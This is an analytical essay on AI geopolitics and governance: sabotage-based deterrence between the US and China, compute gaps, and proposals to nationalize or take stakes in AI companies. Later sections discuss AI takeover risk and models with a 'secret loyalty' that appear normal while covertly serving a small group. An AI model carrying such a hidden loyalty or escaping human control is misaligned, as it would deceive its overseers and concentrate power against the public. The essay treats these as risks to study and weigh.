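Even so, the Soviet Union put the first person into space in 1961, and the United States did not clearly overtake it until the late 1960s. The Soviet Union had fewer long-range missiles than the United States, as satellite photographs had shown by late 1961, but many American politicians had believed it was far ahead. A visible jump can make a state mobilize against a rival that is behind it in the technology that matters most.

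### The threat of sabotage

A rival that could not catch up might try to stop the leader instead. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a form of deterrence based on this threat. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state racing to build superintelligence endangers its rivals because it could either use the AI to dominate them or lose control of it, which would threaten everyone. Rivals would therefore disable the project before it was finished, and a state that expected this would not try to build it. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and think it already describes relations between the United States and China.

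They imagine a rival escalating in steps:

1. It spies on the developer's staff, messages and buildings.
2. It secretly steals model weights, spoils training runs or makes chips fail more often.
3. It openly hacks data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. It attacks those sites physically.
5. It attacks many data centres at once, or threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

The leader could not easily protect its data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues say that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground would take three to five times as long and could push the project's cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars. To keep the standoff stable, they want states to agree on what each step of escalation means, put large data centres far from cities and leave them unfortified. They also want states to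 allow inspections, so that rivals don't attack data centres that only run chatbots.

A superintelligence owned by a company would be as dangerous to China as one owned by the Pentagon. If China threatened the company, the company might gamble that the US government would deter an attack. China would therefore do better to threaten the US government, which would have to deal with an attack on American soil and could order the company to stop.

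### Would the threat work?

A rival can only sabotage a project it knows about. A better training method may need no new buildings, so satellites could miss it. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that a single unknown flaw in the iPhone or the messaging app Slack would be enough to spy on most AI companies, and that the threat of sabotage would help states demand inspections. They may be right that spies could steal documents, but judging how close a project is to superintelligence is much harder, since even METR's staff inside Anthropic could only roughly measure the acceleration of the company's research.

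States would also have to decide what justified an attack. A missile launch is unmistakable, but AI can take over research gradually, as Claude has begun to do at Anthropic, and no particular share of the work would obviously justify sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish AI that helps researchers from AI that does all the research itself, which they call an "intelligence recursion". States could use that as the threshold, but a company could avoid crossing it by keeping a few people nominally involved. Hendrycks and colleagues admit that thresholds are hard to set. A vague threshold might still deter a cautious government, but it would be less likely to deter one that believed it was about to win.

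Threats of physical attack are hard to make credible because an attack could escalate. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless. They expect most politicians to treat superintelligence as science fiction until they see concrete evidence. But they think either country might risk nuclear war, as the United States did over Soviet missiles in Cuba, if the other's AI was plainly improving itself at an explosive rate. Hendrycks and colleagues would have states use cyberattacks before missiles, because many cyberattacks leave few traces. Covert sabotage lowers the risk of war, but a developer that mistakes it for bad luck has no reason to stop.

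Sabotage might also only delay a project. According to Epoch AI, the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. A developer that lost the largest site and moved to one half its size would therefore have about as much computing power as the largest site had seven months earlier. It would probably also have copies of its weights elsewhere. A country could not recover from a full nuclear exchange in seven months. To stop an AI project for years, a rival would have to keep attacking, and each attack would risk war.

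### The Manhattan Trap

Hendrycks and colleagues argue against an American Manhattan Project for AI because satellites could easily spot it and rivals might sabotage it. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) reach a similar conclusion from the assumptions of people who want such a project. Aschenbrenner, for example, assumes that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments will come to understand this. Katzke and Futerman reply that China's leaders would also understand that an American superintelligence could disable their nuclear deterrent, which would give them a strong reason to steal from the project or attack it before it was finished.

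Better security would not solve the problem. If Chinese spies could steal the work, China would keep up. If they couldn't, China would have more reason to attack, and moving everyone to a few secure sites would make the project easier to hit. Katzke and Futerman consider three reasons China might not attack and find a problem with each. China might not grasp what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing, and the United States would not need to race either. The United States might hide the project, but the project's electricity use and its researchers' movements would probably reveal it. Or China might hold back because it expected to win. The race would then be too close for the United States to slow down for safety, because it would lack the lead that Aschenbrenner's plan depends on.

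Katzke and Futerman also argue that a race is not inevitable. They think the contest is closer to a trust dilemma than to a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back if it believes the other will, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. In their example, each state scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0.

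With these scores, a state needs very little trust in its rival to hold back. If it thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, holding back is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is better whenever p is above one in nine, or about 11 percent. But this threshold depends heavily on how much a state values winning alone. If it scored that at 9 instead of 2, it would need to be more than 50 percent confident that its rival would hold back, and above 10 it would always race. Katzke and Futerman give winning alone a low score because the winner might lose control of its AI, or a few people might use it to end democracy. Leaders who expected to be among those few people might score winning alone much higher.

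It is also unclear whether China is racing. Rendall and colleagues do not see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". If he is right, an American national project could create the threat it was meant to counter. A commission that advises Congress on China publicly recommended such a project in 2024, so Chinese officials have had time to consider it. But China's public behaviour is limited evidence about its plans, since a crash programme can be kept secret, as the Soviet nuclear programme was.

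### What governments have done so far

When Washington began to restrict American models in 2026, the Chinese government already had more control over its AI developers than Washington had over American ones. China has regulated generative AI services for the public since August 2023, and many need a security assessment before launch. In early 2025 the press reported that Chinese officials had told leading AI researchers and executives to avoid travelling to the United States. Later that year officials discouraged companies from buying some Nvidia chips, which helped Chinese chipmakers. These measures amount to soft nationalization, but they do not show that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, limits on the industry and the government's priorities have led Chinese developers to compete in other ways.

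China has plenty of electricity, but chips are a harder problem. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes a vast expansion of China's power supply that could help narrow the gap with the US. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) examines Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye estimated its power capacity from the cooling equipment visible in satellite photographs, then used Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips it probably held. They put its computing power at about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, though it could be between 36,000 and 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, has about 14 times as much. Only two of the other Chinese sites they examined seemed likely to match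 Horinger or slightly exceed it.

Horinger is growing, but more slowly than the world's largest sites. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will have 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, at a total cost of $13.3 billion. If the record for the largest site kept doubling every seven months, it would more than quadruple by then, and Horinger would fall from 7 percent of the record to about 3 percent.

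In April 2025 the European Commission set out plans for up to five "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced AI chips each. By November 2026 the plan had grown to seven sites at a cost of about €30 billion, according to Xinhua. If each site held 100,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips, and each chip equals 2.5 H100s, as Cottier and Bye estimate, the seven together would have about one and a half times the computing power Colossus 2 has today. That would be useful to European companies and governments but would not put Europe ahead of the United States.

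American allies had a more urgent reason to act after June 2026, when their businesses and government users lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without warning or any remedy under their contracts (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*). Woodward and Rogoyski argue that countries may come to need frontier models for cyber defence, but that few could train their own, because the United States and China have about 90 percent of the relevant computing power. They advise smaller countries to negotiate guaranteed access, run models on their own computers and pool resources with their neighbours. They also suggest keeping models with downloadable weights as a backup. The best of these are Chinese, so American restrictions could make allies more dependent on China.

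### Has the lead narrowed?

Chinese developers were catching up before 2026. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese systems from 9 percent to 2 percent in thirteen months. In April 2026, DeepSeek estimated that it was three to six months behind the leaders. In November, Dan Wang put the American lead at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) says the lead has grown to nine months. These estimates come from different people, and DeepSeek had a reason to understate how far behind it was, so they don't prove that the lead has grown. But they don't suggest that it shrank in 2026 either.

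Tests of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, are consistent with this. Woodward and Rogoyski describe an assessment in which British and American government testers had the model attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. Kimi K3 was the most capable downloadable model for hacking that the testers had seen, but it fell well short of the best American models. It reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached 28.5 with their safeguards switched off. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the best American models.

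Estimates of the gap in computing power are larger. Wang estimates that the United States has about seven times as much as China, and Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates nine times as much. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, put Huawei's output of computing power at roughly a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's, and think Huawei is unlikely to catch up by 2030. A shortage of advanced memory chips is one constraint on Huawei's output. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of these chips in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

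China has stayed close partly by using American technology. According to ServerNews' *China Bypasses US Sanctions through the Cloud* (2026), a Russian report citing the South China Morning Post, China will have remote access to the equivalent of a million H100s in foreign data centres this year. That is about twelve times Horinger's capacity, and the forecast for the end of 2027 is 2.8 million. The Council on Foreign Relations estimated that buying three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. Parekh reports that in November the US government and American AI companies acted against chip smuggling, chip rental and the copying of American models by training on their answers.

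So far, mobilization has raised spending without visibly narrowing the American lead, although China might have fallen further behind without it. No government has begun a crash programme on the scale of Stalin's, so how fast one could work is unknown. Such a programme would take years to fix China's chip shortage. In the first months after an American jump, when a company's advantage would matter most, China would have to rely on chips it already had or could rent, or turn to theft and sabotage.

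## Should governments nationalize AI companies?

People who want public ownership of AI companies have different reasons. Some want to take a dangerous technology out of private hands. Others want to share the companies' profits with the public, end the military's dependence on a few suppliers, or rescue the companies if investors pull out. Most of these aims don't require a full takeover, and only some relate to a jump in capability.

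### Too dangerous for private owners

In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) argues that the US government should seize the AI companies without compensating their owners. Ackerman, a national security journalist, first published the argument on the news site Zeteo at the end of October. He sees AI as a weapon of mass destruction held by a few oligarchs, so he thinks the dispute is about whether they or the people are sovereign.

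Much of Ackerman's evidence comes from inside the industry. Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic, saying that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Ackerman also attacks a draft bill that Anthropic supports. He says the bill would let regulators block a model only if it risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing about $1 billion of damage.

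Some readers thought the column called for a bailout of the companies, and one told Ackerman that France had paid industry huge sums for its nationalizations in the 1980s. Ackerman replied that the owners should get nothing and proposed using the Defense Production Act. That act no longer lets a president take property, and the Constitution requires compensation, so his plan would need a new law and would probably still be very expensive.

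He also undercuts his own premise by calling the executives "con men cosplaying as Oppenheimers" and saying that outsiders cannot tell whether the companies are building an extinction machine or committing fraud. That uncertainty gives the government a good reason to send in inspectors, which would cost far less than a seizure and could show whether one was necessary.

Ackerman also faces the problem of who would control the models. He objects that the industry is embedding itself in the security state, but a seizure under a defence law would give the models to the president and the Pentagon. He is writing for a future American left, so he presumably has a different president in mind, but control would still pass to whoever won the following election.

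### If investors lose confidence

Ackerman would pay the owners nothing, whereas the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders would wait until the companies were worth little. In their August 2026 essay, they doubt that OpenAI and Anthropic can earn a lasting profit. A frontier model is very expensive to train and loses its value within months, when a newer one appears. The best models behave similarly, which holds prices down, and competitors a few months behind give theirs away.

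If the companies failed, Schneier and Sanders would split each in two. The part that develops models would become something like a national laboratory, overseen by Congress. The data centres would become utilities, with local or regional owners and strict rules on prices. Public labs could then share their work instead of repeating each other's training runs, and could train on properly licensed data. Executives and investors would not get large payouts. Researchers would receive civil service pay and could leave if they disliked it.

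Many staff would probably leave a nationalized lab for higher pay, although after a crash fewer private labs could afford to offer it. A harder problem is that a government that bought a frontier model would own an outdated one within a year unless it kept paying for new training. Schneier and Sanders put all the research and development that Congress funds at $200 billion, and AI companies already spend hundreds of billions a year on equipment. A public lab would therefore almost certainly move more slowly. Schneier and Sanders would welcome that, because they call the pursuit of AGI "fanciful" and want to weigh each training run's cost against its public benefit.

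So far investors have kept putting money into AI companies, as Anthropic's stock market debut in November showed. A jump in capability would attract more investors, so governments would be less likely to use a plan to nationalize the companies if investors pull out.

### Half the stock

Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of each large AI company while they are still valuable. On 18 June he introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) describes a one-time tax, payable in stock, that would give the public half of every AI company with annual sales above $200 million. Companies with other businesses would have to split off their AI operations so that the tax applied only to those. A sovereign wealth fund is a state investment fund that usually saves surplus government revenue (Schena,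 2026), but this one would start with the shares collected through the tax.

Bernie Sanders's bill to create an AI sovereign wealth fund is about both money and control. According to his Senate office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the president would nominate seven commissioners from a bipartisan list provided by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. The commissioners would vote the public's shares to block harmful decisions, including ones that would put many people out of work. Sanders says the public must have the ability to "slow it down".

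Sanders's office expects the fund to be worth $7 trillion and to pay out 5 percent a year. That is $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each of about 340 million Americans. But the bill forbids the fund to sell its shares, so Sanders expects the cash to come from dividends. If the fund owned half of every company, the companies would have to pay $700 billion a year in total dividends for the fund to receive $350 billion. Sanders acknowledges that many of them are not yet profitable. The first payments would probably be much smaller than $1,000, if they came at all.

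Policy analysts told The Center Square, a news service, that the bill would put American companies at a disadvantage and drive them abroad. Its rules against moving offshore to avoid the tax could keep existing companies in the United States but could not stop a founder from starting a new one in another country. The bill had no cosponsors when Sanders introduced it, and it will lapse in January unless Congress passes it by then.

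### How a government gets a stake

A stake can give the state money, votes or a veto, and people who say the public should "own part of AI" often don't specify which. The choice comes up in the course of five steps:

1. The company provides shares, whether it sells them, donates them or pays them as a tax. Suppose a company with 95 million shares issues 5 million new ones to the government. The government then owns 5 percent, and a founder who had 10 percent is left with 9.5 percent.
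2. A public body takes custody of the shares. Fortune (2026) reports that the administration would probably need approval from Congress, or would have to use a body linked to the government.
3. The two sides agree on what rights come with the shares. Ordinary voting shares help to elect directors, a board seat brings information and a voice, and a golden share carries a veto over named decisions.
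4. The shares produce cash only if the company pays dividends or the government sells.
5. Officials decide who benefits. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favours a sovereign wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would put the shares towards Trump Accounts, the government's investment accounts for children, according to Fortune.

Shareholders vote on directors and on major decisions such as mergers, but managers decide what to train and when to release it. A government with 5 percent of the votes could not stop a training run. Under the Sanders bill, the commission could block any proposal that needed a majority of shareholder votes, but it could not pass one if all the other owners voted against it. It would have more influence through its directors, because Sanders wants the public to have as many board seats as the other owners, which would let the public's directors block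 a plan that came before the board.

### From Intel to OpenAI

The Trump administration's model for such deals is the chipmaker Intel. In August 2025 the government acquired 9.9 percent of the company for $8.9 billion, mostly using money that Intel was already due to receive. According to Particle.news' *Trump Says He Should Have Sought a Bigger U.S. Stake in Intel*, $5.7 billion came from converted grants under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law to support domestic chipmaking, and $3.2 billion came from other awards. The government gained very little control over Intel, because it took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters.

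By May 2026 the investment had risen sharply in value, to more than $50 billion, according to Quartz (2026), and President Trump said he should have asked for more. He suggested that the government could sell its shares slowly, Malay Mail (2026) reports.

On 5 June 2026 Trump said the government might take stakes in AI companies too. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he told reporters, according to Lichtenberg. He said he had spoken to AI executives about the idea, but the Washington Examiner's *Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk* reports that it surprised some of the leading companies. Vice President JD Vance later described the aim as "pre-distribution", or giving people a stake in the companies instead of cash, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms*.

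OpenAI had encouraged the idea of a public stake in AI. In April it proposed a "public wealth fund" that would give every citizen a share of the growth AI brings. In early July, the Financial Times reported that Sam Altman had discussed giving the government 5 percent of the company. He also wanted the other leading developers to give 5 percent, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026). *OpenAI's 5% stake pitch pulls AI deeper into Washington* (Wang, 2026) explains the offer as an attempt to ease political pressure over the risks of OpenAI's models and over who should share in the profits.

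A source told Reuters that Anthropic and the White House had never discussed a government stake in the company, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). Dario Amodei has suggested other ways to share the gains from AI. If AI permanently reduces the demand for workers, he would consider a universal basic income, which governments could fund by taxing AI companies or capital gains.

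Trump spoke to TIME on 28 September, the day after he dined with Amodei. In *Trump tells TIME the US might take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*, Stan (2026) reports that Trump said no when asked whether he would nationalize the leading AI companies. When the interviewers asked why the government didn't take shares in them, as it had with Intel, he replied, "I might. Maybe I could do that." He also told TIME (2026) that companies that seek regulation are inviting officials who "can put you out of business". By early December, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had announced a government stake.

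A 5 percent stake in Anthropic and OpenAI would pay each American only about $22 a year, if a fund held the stake and paid out 5 percent of its value annually, as the Sanders bill proposes for its much larger fund. At Anthropic's first closing price and OpenAI's target valuation, the two companies are together worth about $3 trillion, so the stake would be worth about $150 billion.

### Would a part-owner restrain the company?

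Schneier and Nathan Sanders share the senator's goals but think a public stake would undermine them. In Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, published in June, they argue that a government with shares to protect would want the companies to grow, and so would be tempted to relax rules, suppress competition and promote AI where people don't need it. If the fund owned part of Nvidia, its managers would push chip sales as eagerly as any private investor. They point to Norway, where they believe the sovereign wealth fund's large stakes in oil companies have done more to discourage the government from acting on climate change than to change the companies.

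Owning a stake in an AI company could give the government a financial reason not to stop dangerous work. Trump already praises the government's Intel stake for the money it has made. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that 2 percent of a $3 trillion company is worth $60 billion, and notes that such a holding would give the government a financial incentive to help the company grow. If that company then made a dangerous breakthrough, its shares would soar, and the officials deciding whether to stop it would have to weigh the danger against a large gain for the Treasury.

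Schneier and Nathan Sanders would raise the money through taxes instead, such as a tax on the energy that data centres use. A tax also gives the Treasury a financial interest in the industry's growth, but it does not tie public money to the success of particular companies. Senator Sanders wants people to have "the ability to stand up and say no", and he could object that a tax gives the public no say over what the companies build. But Congress could give a regulator the power to say no without buying shares.

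Wilkins and Tucker (2026) argue in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* that critics of public equity overlook its "civic dividends". A government stake can do more than earn money. The administration holds a golden share in U.S. Steel, which the Japanese company Nippon Steel bought in 2025, and has used it to keep the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. Steelworkers there might well consider that a civic dividend. A future president might use a similar veto over an AI company to stop a dangerous release, or to protect jobs in a state he needed to win.

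### A public competitor

The government could also build its own AI. In *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024), Ganesh Sitaraman, a law professor who directs the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, and Alex Pascal, a former White House official, argue that it should do so for national security. They propose that the government own data centres, train models for public purposes and hire the experts to run them. Private companies would continue to operate, under rules like those for public utilities.

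Their main concern is the government's dependence on private companies. They point to Elon Musk's control of Starlink in Ukraine and ask whether one person should be able to undermine American policy. A supplier with no competitors can also overcharge, or withhold its product because its leaders disagree with the government. In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which began about a year and a half later, a public model would have given the Pentagon a fallback, though it could also turn to other companies.

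The utility rules aim to keep the market open. Lawmakers once banned railroads from owning companies whose goods they carried, because a railroad that owned a coal company, for example, could ruin rival coal companies by overcharging them for shipping. Sitaraman and Pascal would similarly separate chipmakers, cloud providers and model developers. They would also require each to serve all customers on equal terms, and would limit foreign ownership.

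Public AI programmes would have difficulty keeping up with private companies. In *A critique of the call for public AI*, Lockwood (2024), who works on AI infrastructure, complains that papers like Sitaraman and Pascal's often rely on ideas six months out of date, which is "an eternity in the AI industry". Money is a bigger obstacle. Sitaraman and Pascal consider existing programmes far too small. They cite a $455 million budget request for an Energy Department AI programme, which is less than a quarter of one percent of what AI companies spend on equipment in a year.

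Switzerland built a public model, Apertus, on a modest budget, using properly licensed data and public supercomputers. Schneier and Nathan Sanders, who want an American equivalent, concede that it does not seriously compete with the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A slightly outdated public model could still handle benefit claims or keep an agency running if a supplier withdrew, but it would be little help against a company whose power came from being far ahead of everyone else.

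### Political control

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, opposes public ownership in every form, from outright nationalization to equity stakes and profit-sharing partnerships. He argues that any of these would put officials in charge of choosing which companies and technical approaches deserve support. Some of today's leading AI firms were unknown a few years ago, and he doubts that official reviews would have approved them.

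This objection is strong against a single national project, and fairly strong against turning OpenAI and Anthropic into public laboratories. It is much weaker against Sitaraman and Pascal's proposal, which would add a competitor without removing any. They also think history supports them, because federal research programmes have produced many important technologies. Both sides can cite the internet as evidence, since it began as a military research network and then grew in a lightly regulated market.

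Thierer has a better reply to Sitaraman and Pascal's utility rules. He quotes the economist Alfred Kahn, who warned that regulators responsible for an industry come to confuse the public interest with the interests of existing companies. President Carter later put Kahn in charge of the board that regulated airlines. Kahn decided that it was beyond reform and helped to abolish it. But that board decided which airlines could fly each route and what they could charge, whereas Sitaraman and Pascal mostly want rules that stop big companies from shutting out small ones. Companies could still capture the regulators under such rules, though the regulators would have fewer ways to favour them.

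Thierer worries most about speech. People increasingly get their information from AI models, and if the government owned part of the developers, officials could pressure them to change the models' answers. He quotes David Sacks, who fears that nationalization would speed up a "corporate-government fusion we're already sliding toward". Sacks warns conservatives that a future administration could use whatever powers they create.

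This is a serious answer to Ackerman, who worries about what oligarchs might do with AI but says little about what a president might do with it. It also applies to Senator Sanders, whose independent commission would protect the public only if the president could not fire its members at will. But private ownership is a weaker defence than Thierer implies. He himself cites the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, who has threatened to revoke broadcasters' licences over their news coverage. The government owns none of those broadcasters, and it owned no part of Anthropic when it blacklisted the company or forced its models off the market.

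### Bostrom's alternative

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, takes the dangers as seriously as Ackerman does but wants ownership to stay private and spread across the world. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that one or more companies develop AGI and let people and governments everywhere buy their shares. The host government, probably the United States, would write the safety rules and could ban a product, vet staff, or halt development of more advanced models until the company met certain standards. But it would promise not to nationalize the company or tax away its profits.

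Bostrom hopes that wide ownership would protect the arrangement. Politicians and wealthy people in many countries would hold shares and so have a personal reason to oppose a seizure. A rival such as China could also buy shares, perhaps up to 20 percent for any one country, and might then be a little less desperate to race or to sabotage the project. Bostrom doesn't expect this to end China's own efforts.

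Bostrom also argues that his plan would be fairer than an American takeover. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. Americans are 4.2 percent of the world's people, so if they owned an AGI project equally and nobody else owned any of it, the global Gini coefficient for its ownership would be about 0.96 (1 − 0.042). Bostrom estimates that global stock ownership is slightly more equal, at 0.90 to 0.92.

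The comparison is reversed within the United States. Equal ownership by all citizens would give Americans a Gini coefficient of zero, whereas the richest 1 percent now own 54 percent of American public equities, according to Bostrom. His argument should persuade someone who weighs foreigners' interests equally with Americans', but Senator Sanders is addressing American voters.

Wide ownership does not guarantee wide control. Bostrom suggests three classes of share, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each, and would allow founders to hold the 1,000-vote shares. If founders held 1 percent of the company's shares, all in that class, and everyone else held single-vote shares, the founders would have 91 percent of the votes (1,000 out of 1,099). Bostrom says the numbers are only illustrative and that votes should ideally be widespread too, but his model would let founders keep control, as they often insist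 on doing.

The defences he suggests against expropriation would also partly protect a company from a government that was frightened and had good reason to stop it. The company could keep data centres and model weights in several countries, and foreign governments could hold cryptographic keys. For example, nine countries might each hold a key, and the data centres would run only while at least four of them kept sending signed messages. Any six could then shut the centres down if the United States seized the company. These measures would make a seizure less attractive, but weights stored abroad are also harder for American regulators to reach.

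Bostrom recognizes that ordinary rule-making would be too slow if AI improved very fast. He suggests regular meetings between the company and a government task force, or stationing officials inside the company. With enough of these measures, his model starts to resemble Aschenbrenner's joint venture, except that it has foreign shareholders. Anthropic's stock market listing has since brought the industry closer to his ideal, but the June 2026 directive showed how easily the host government could bar foreigners, even those who owned shares, from using a company's best model.

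### What the state would gain

The table compares what each plan would give the government, and why its supporters want it.

| Plan | Share of profits | Votes and board seats | Control over models | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stake like the one in Intel | About 10% | No board seat; votes mostly follow the board | None | A return on public money |
| OpenAI's reported offer | 5% | Not disclosed | None reported | Political pressure over risks and profits |
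| Senator Sanders's bill | 50% | Half the votes and half the board | A power to block plans that reach the board | Jobs, wealth and the power of a few owners |
| Public laboratories, if the companies fail | All | All | Full | Loss of investors' confidence |
| Ackerman's seizure | All | All | Full | Danger |
| Public AI beside private companies | None from private companies | None | Full over public models; market rules for private ones | Military dependence on a few suppliers |
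| Bostrom's open investment | Taxes, and profits on any shares it buys | Only through shares it buys | A power to ban products or halt development | The approach of AGI |

Only Ackerman and Bostrom base their arguments mainly on how powerful AI could become, and they reach opposite conclusions about ownership. Sitaraman and Pascal expect dependence on private suppliers to become more dangerous as AI improves, but gradual progress would worry them as much as a sudden leap. The proposals with the most political support, from Trump and Senator Sanders, are mainly about wealth and jobs.

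A capability jump could still help those proposals, because it would raise share prices and frighten workers. It might therefore lead to public ownership that does little to restrain the company that made the jump. The Sanders bill would restrain the company more than a 5 percent stake would, since the commission could use its votes to slow development. But the bill would first have to pass Congress, and the commission would need seven Senate confirmations, so it could help in an emergency only if it were already in place.

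### What voters want

In a June 2026 Verasight poll of 1,690 American adults, 69 percent favoured making AI companies transfer half their stock to a public fund, according to The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half*. Support was highest among people under 30, at 81 percent (Verasight, 2026). Even when the question linked the idea to Senator Sanders, 48 percent of Republicans supported it.

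Other questions have produced very different answers. In August 2025, only 23 percent of voters told Napolitan News Service (2025) that it was appropriate for the government to take a significant stake in a private company. When asked about Intel in particular, 43 percent favoured a stake and 38 percent opposed it, and more wanted the government to sell its shares quickly than to keep them. In another survey that month, reported by The Washington Times (2025), 62 percent supported stakes in national security firms that receive taxpayers' money.

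Opinion may have shifted between the surveys. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* reports that 52 percent of voters now consider big technology companies a greater threat to the country than big government, up from 35 percent in 2019. But wording probably also explains much of the difference. A fund that pays people sounds better to them than a government that owns companies, and the Sanders bill would create both. The Verasight survey found more agreement on a power that requires no ownership. InvestmentNews' *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry’s economic benefits grows* reports that 81 percent would let the government block the release of AI systems it considered too risky.

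## Does intervention spread power or move it to the state?

When a government restrains an AI company, the power the company loses may go to its competitors and customers or to officials. In their Forethought paper, Hadshar and Davidson ask how merging Western AGI development into one project would affect the distribution of power. They consider such a merger plausible but not inevitable. It is close to the most extreme form of intervention, so its effects on power are the easiest to see.

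### What a merger would take away

If the US government merged three equally large AI companies, the new project would have three times the computing power of any of them. Hadshar and Davidson worry at least as much that the companies would no longer check each other's claims. A company's competitors employ engineers who can tell when its claims about a model are false, and the competitors profit from exposing them. After a merger, those engineers would all work for the project. Reporters and professors could still ask questions, but few of them could check the answers.

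Customers would lose too. Competing companies have to sell better models sooner and at lower prices, whereas a project without competitors could keep its best model for itself. Hadshar and Davidson expect future AI to give people who can use it much more control over their own lives, so they think losing access would matter far more than missing out on a better chatbot. Customers abroad would be especially exposed. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the fifty top-ranked general-purpose models all come from the United States or China, and that almost every other country uses them through online services. After an American merger, those countries would have only one American supplier, and it could cut them off.

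A merger would also bring AI development closer to the president, who doesn't have time to become deeply involved in five companies at once. With a single project, the White House would have steady access to the best AI, and the project would have access to the state's money, intelligence and police, so each would be less able to restrain the other.

Hadshar and Davidson think these changes would make a coup more likely, partly because a single project could more easily hide a secret loyalty. A model has a secret loyalty if it appears to work normally but covertly serves one person or a small group. With several developers, experts at another company might discover it. But a dishonest chief executive can also use competition as an excuse to skip the checks that would reveal it.

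### Is a single project safer?

Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that a single project would be "probably net bad", because it would concentrate power. They call their paper a rough research note and list several ways this guess could be wrong. For example, the government might be unable to protect several companies from spies, regulators might fail to stop the companies from racing, or China might not speed up in response to a merger. They also think a good version of either arrangement, a single project or several companies, would be much better than a bad version of the other.

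People who favour a single project are often more worried about AI takeover, in which humans lose control of AI. If a model behaves strangely, a developer without competitors can stop without being overtaken. Hadshar and Davidson put the risk of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10 percent, which they say is lower than many people's estimates. People who agree about how a merger would affect power can still disagree about whether it is a good idea, because their estimates of takeover risk differ. Suppose a merger would cut the chance of an AI takeover by a quarter and raise the chance of extreme power concentration by 5 percentage points. Someone who thinks the chance of takeover is 40 percent would expect the merger to remove 10 points of risk and add 5. Someone who puts it at 8 percent would expect the merger to remove 2 points and add 5.

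Some critics expect a government project to be slower, which they count as an advantage because it would leave more time for safety research. They cite nuclear fusion, where they say many teams learned quickly in the 1960s, but progress slowed once most of the money went to a few large reactors. Others think fusion slowed down because the magnets and materials it needed did not exist yet. Even if the critics are right about fusion, a bureaucracy that slowed everything down would slow safety research too.

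Critics also argue that several companies are only as secure as the weakest of them. If three companies have equally good models, and spies have an independent 10 percent chance of stealing each one, the chance that at least one model is stolen is about 27 percent (1 − 0.9³). A single project would be safer if its risk stayed below 27 percent. Hadshar and Davidson agree that a single project would be harder to steal from, but they think foreign governments would try harder and start sooner, so they are unsure whether a merger would make theft less likely.

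Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers a later stage, an intelligence explosion in which the first project to build AGI could gain a large enough lead to effectively govern the world. A company is the least likely kind of project to gain that power, because its own government has an army, can monitor its work and can take it over. No one has the same control over a government's project, although other countries could threaten war or withhold chipmaking equipment.

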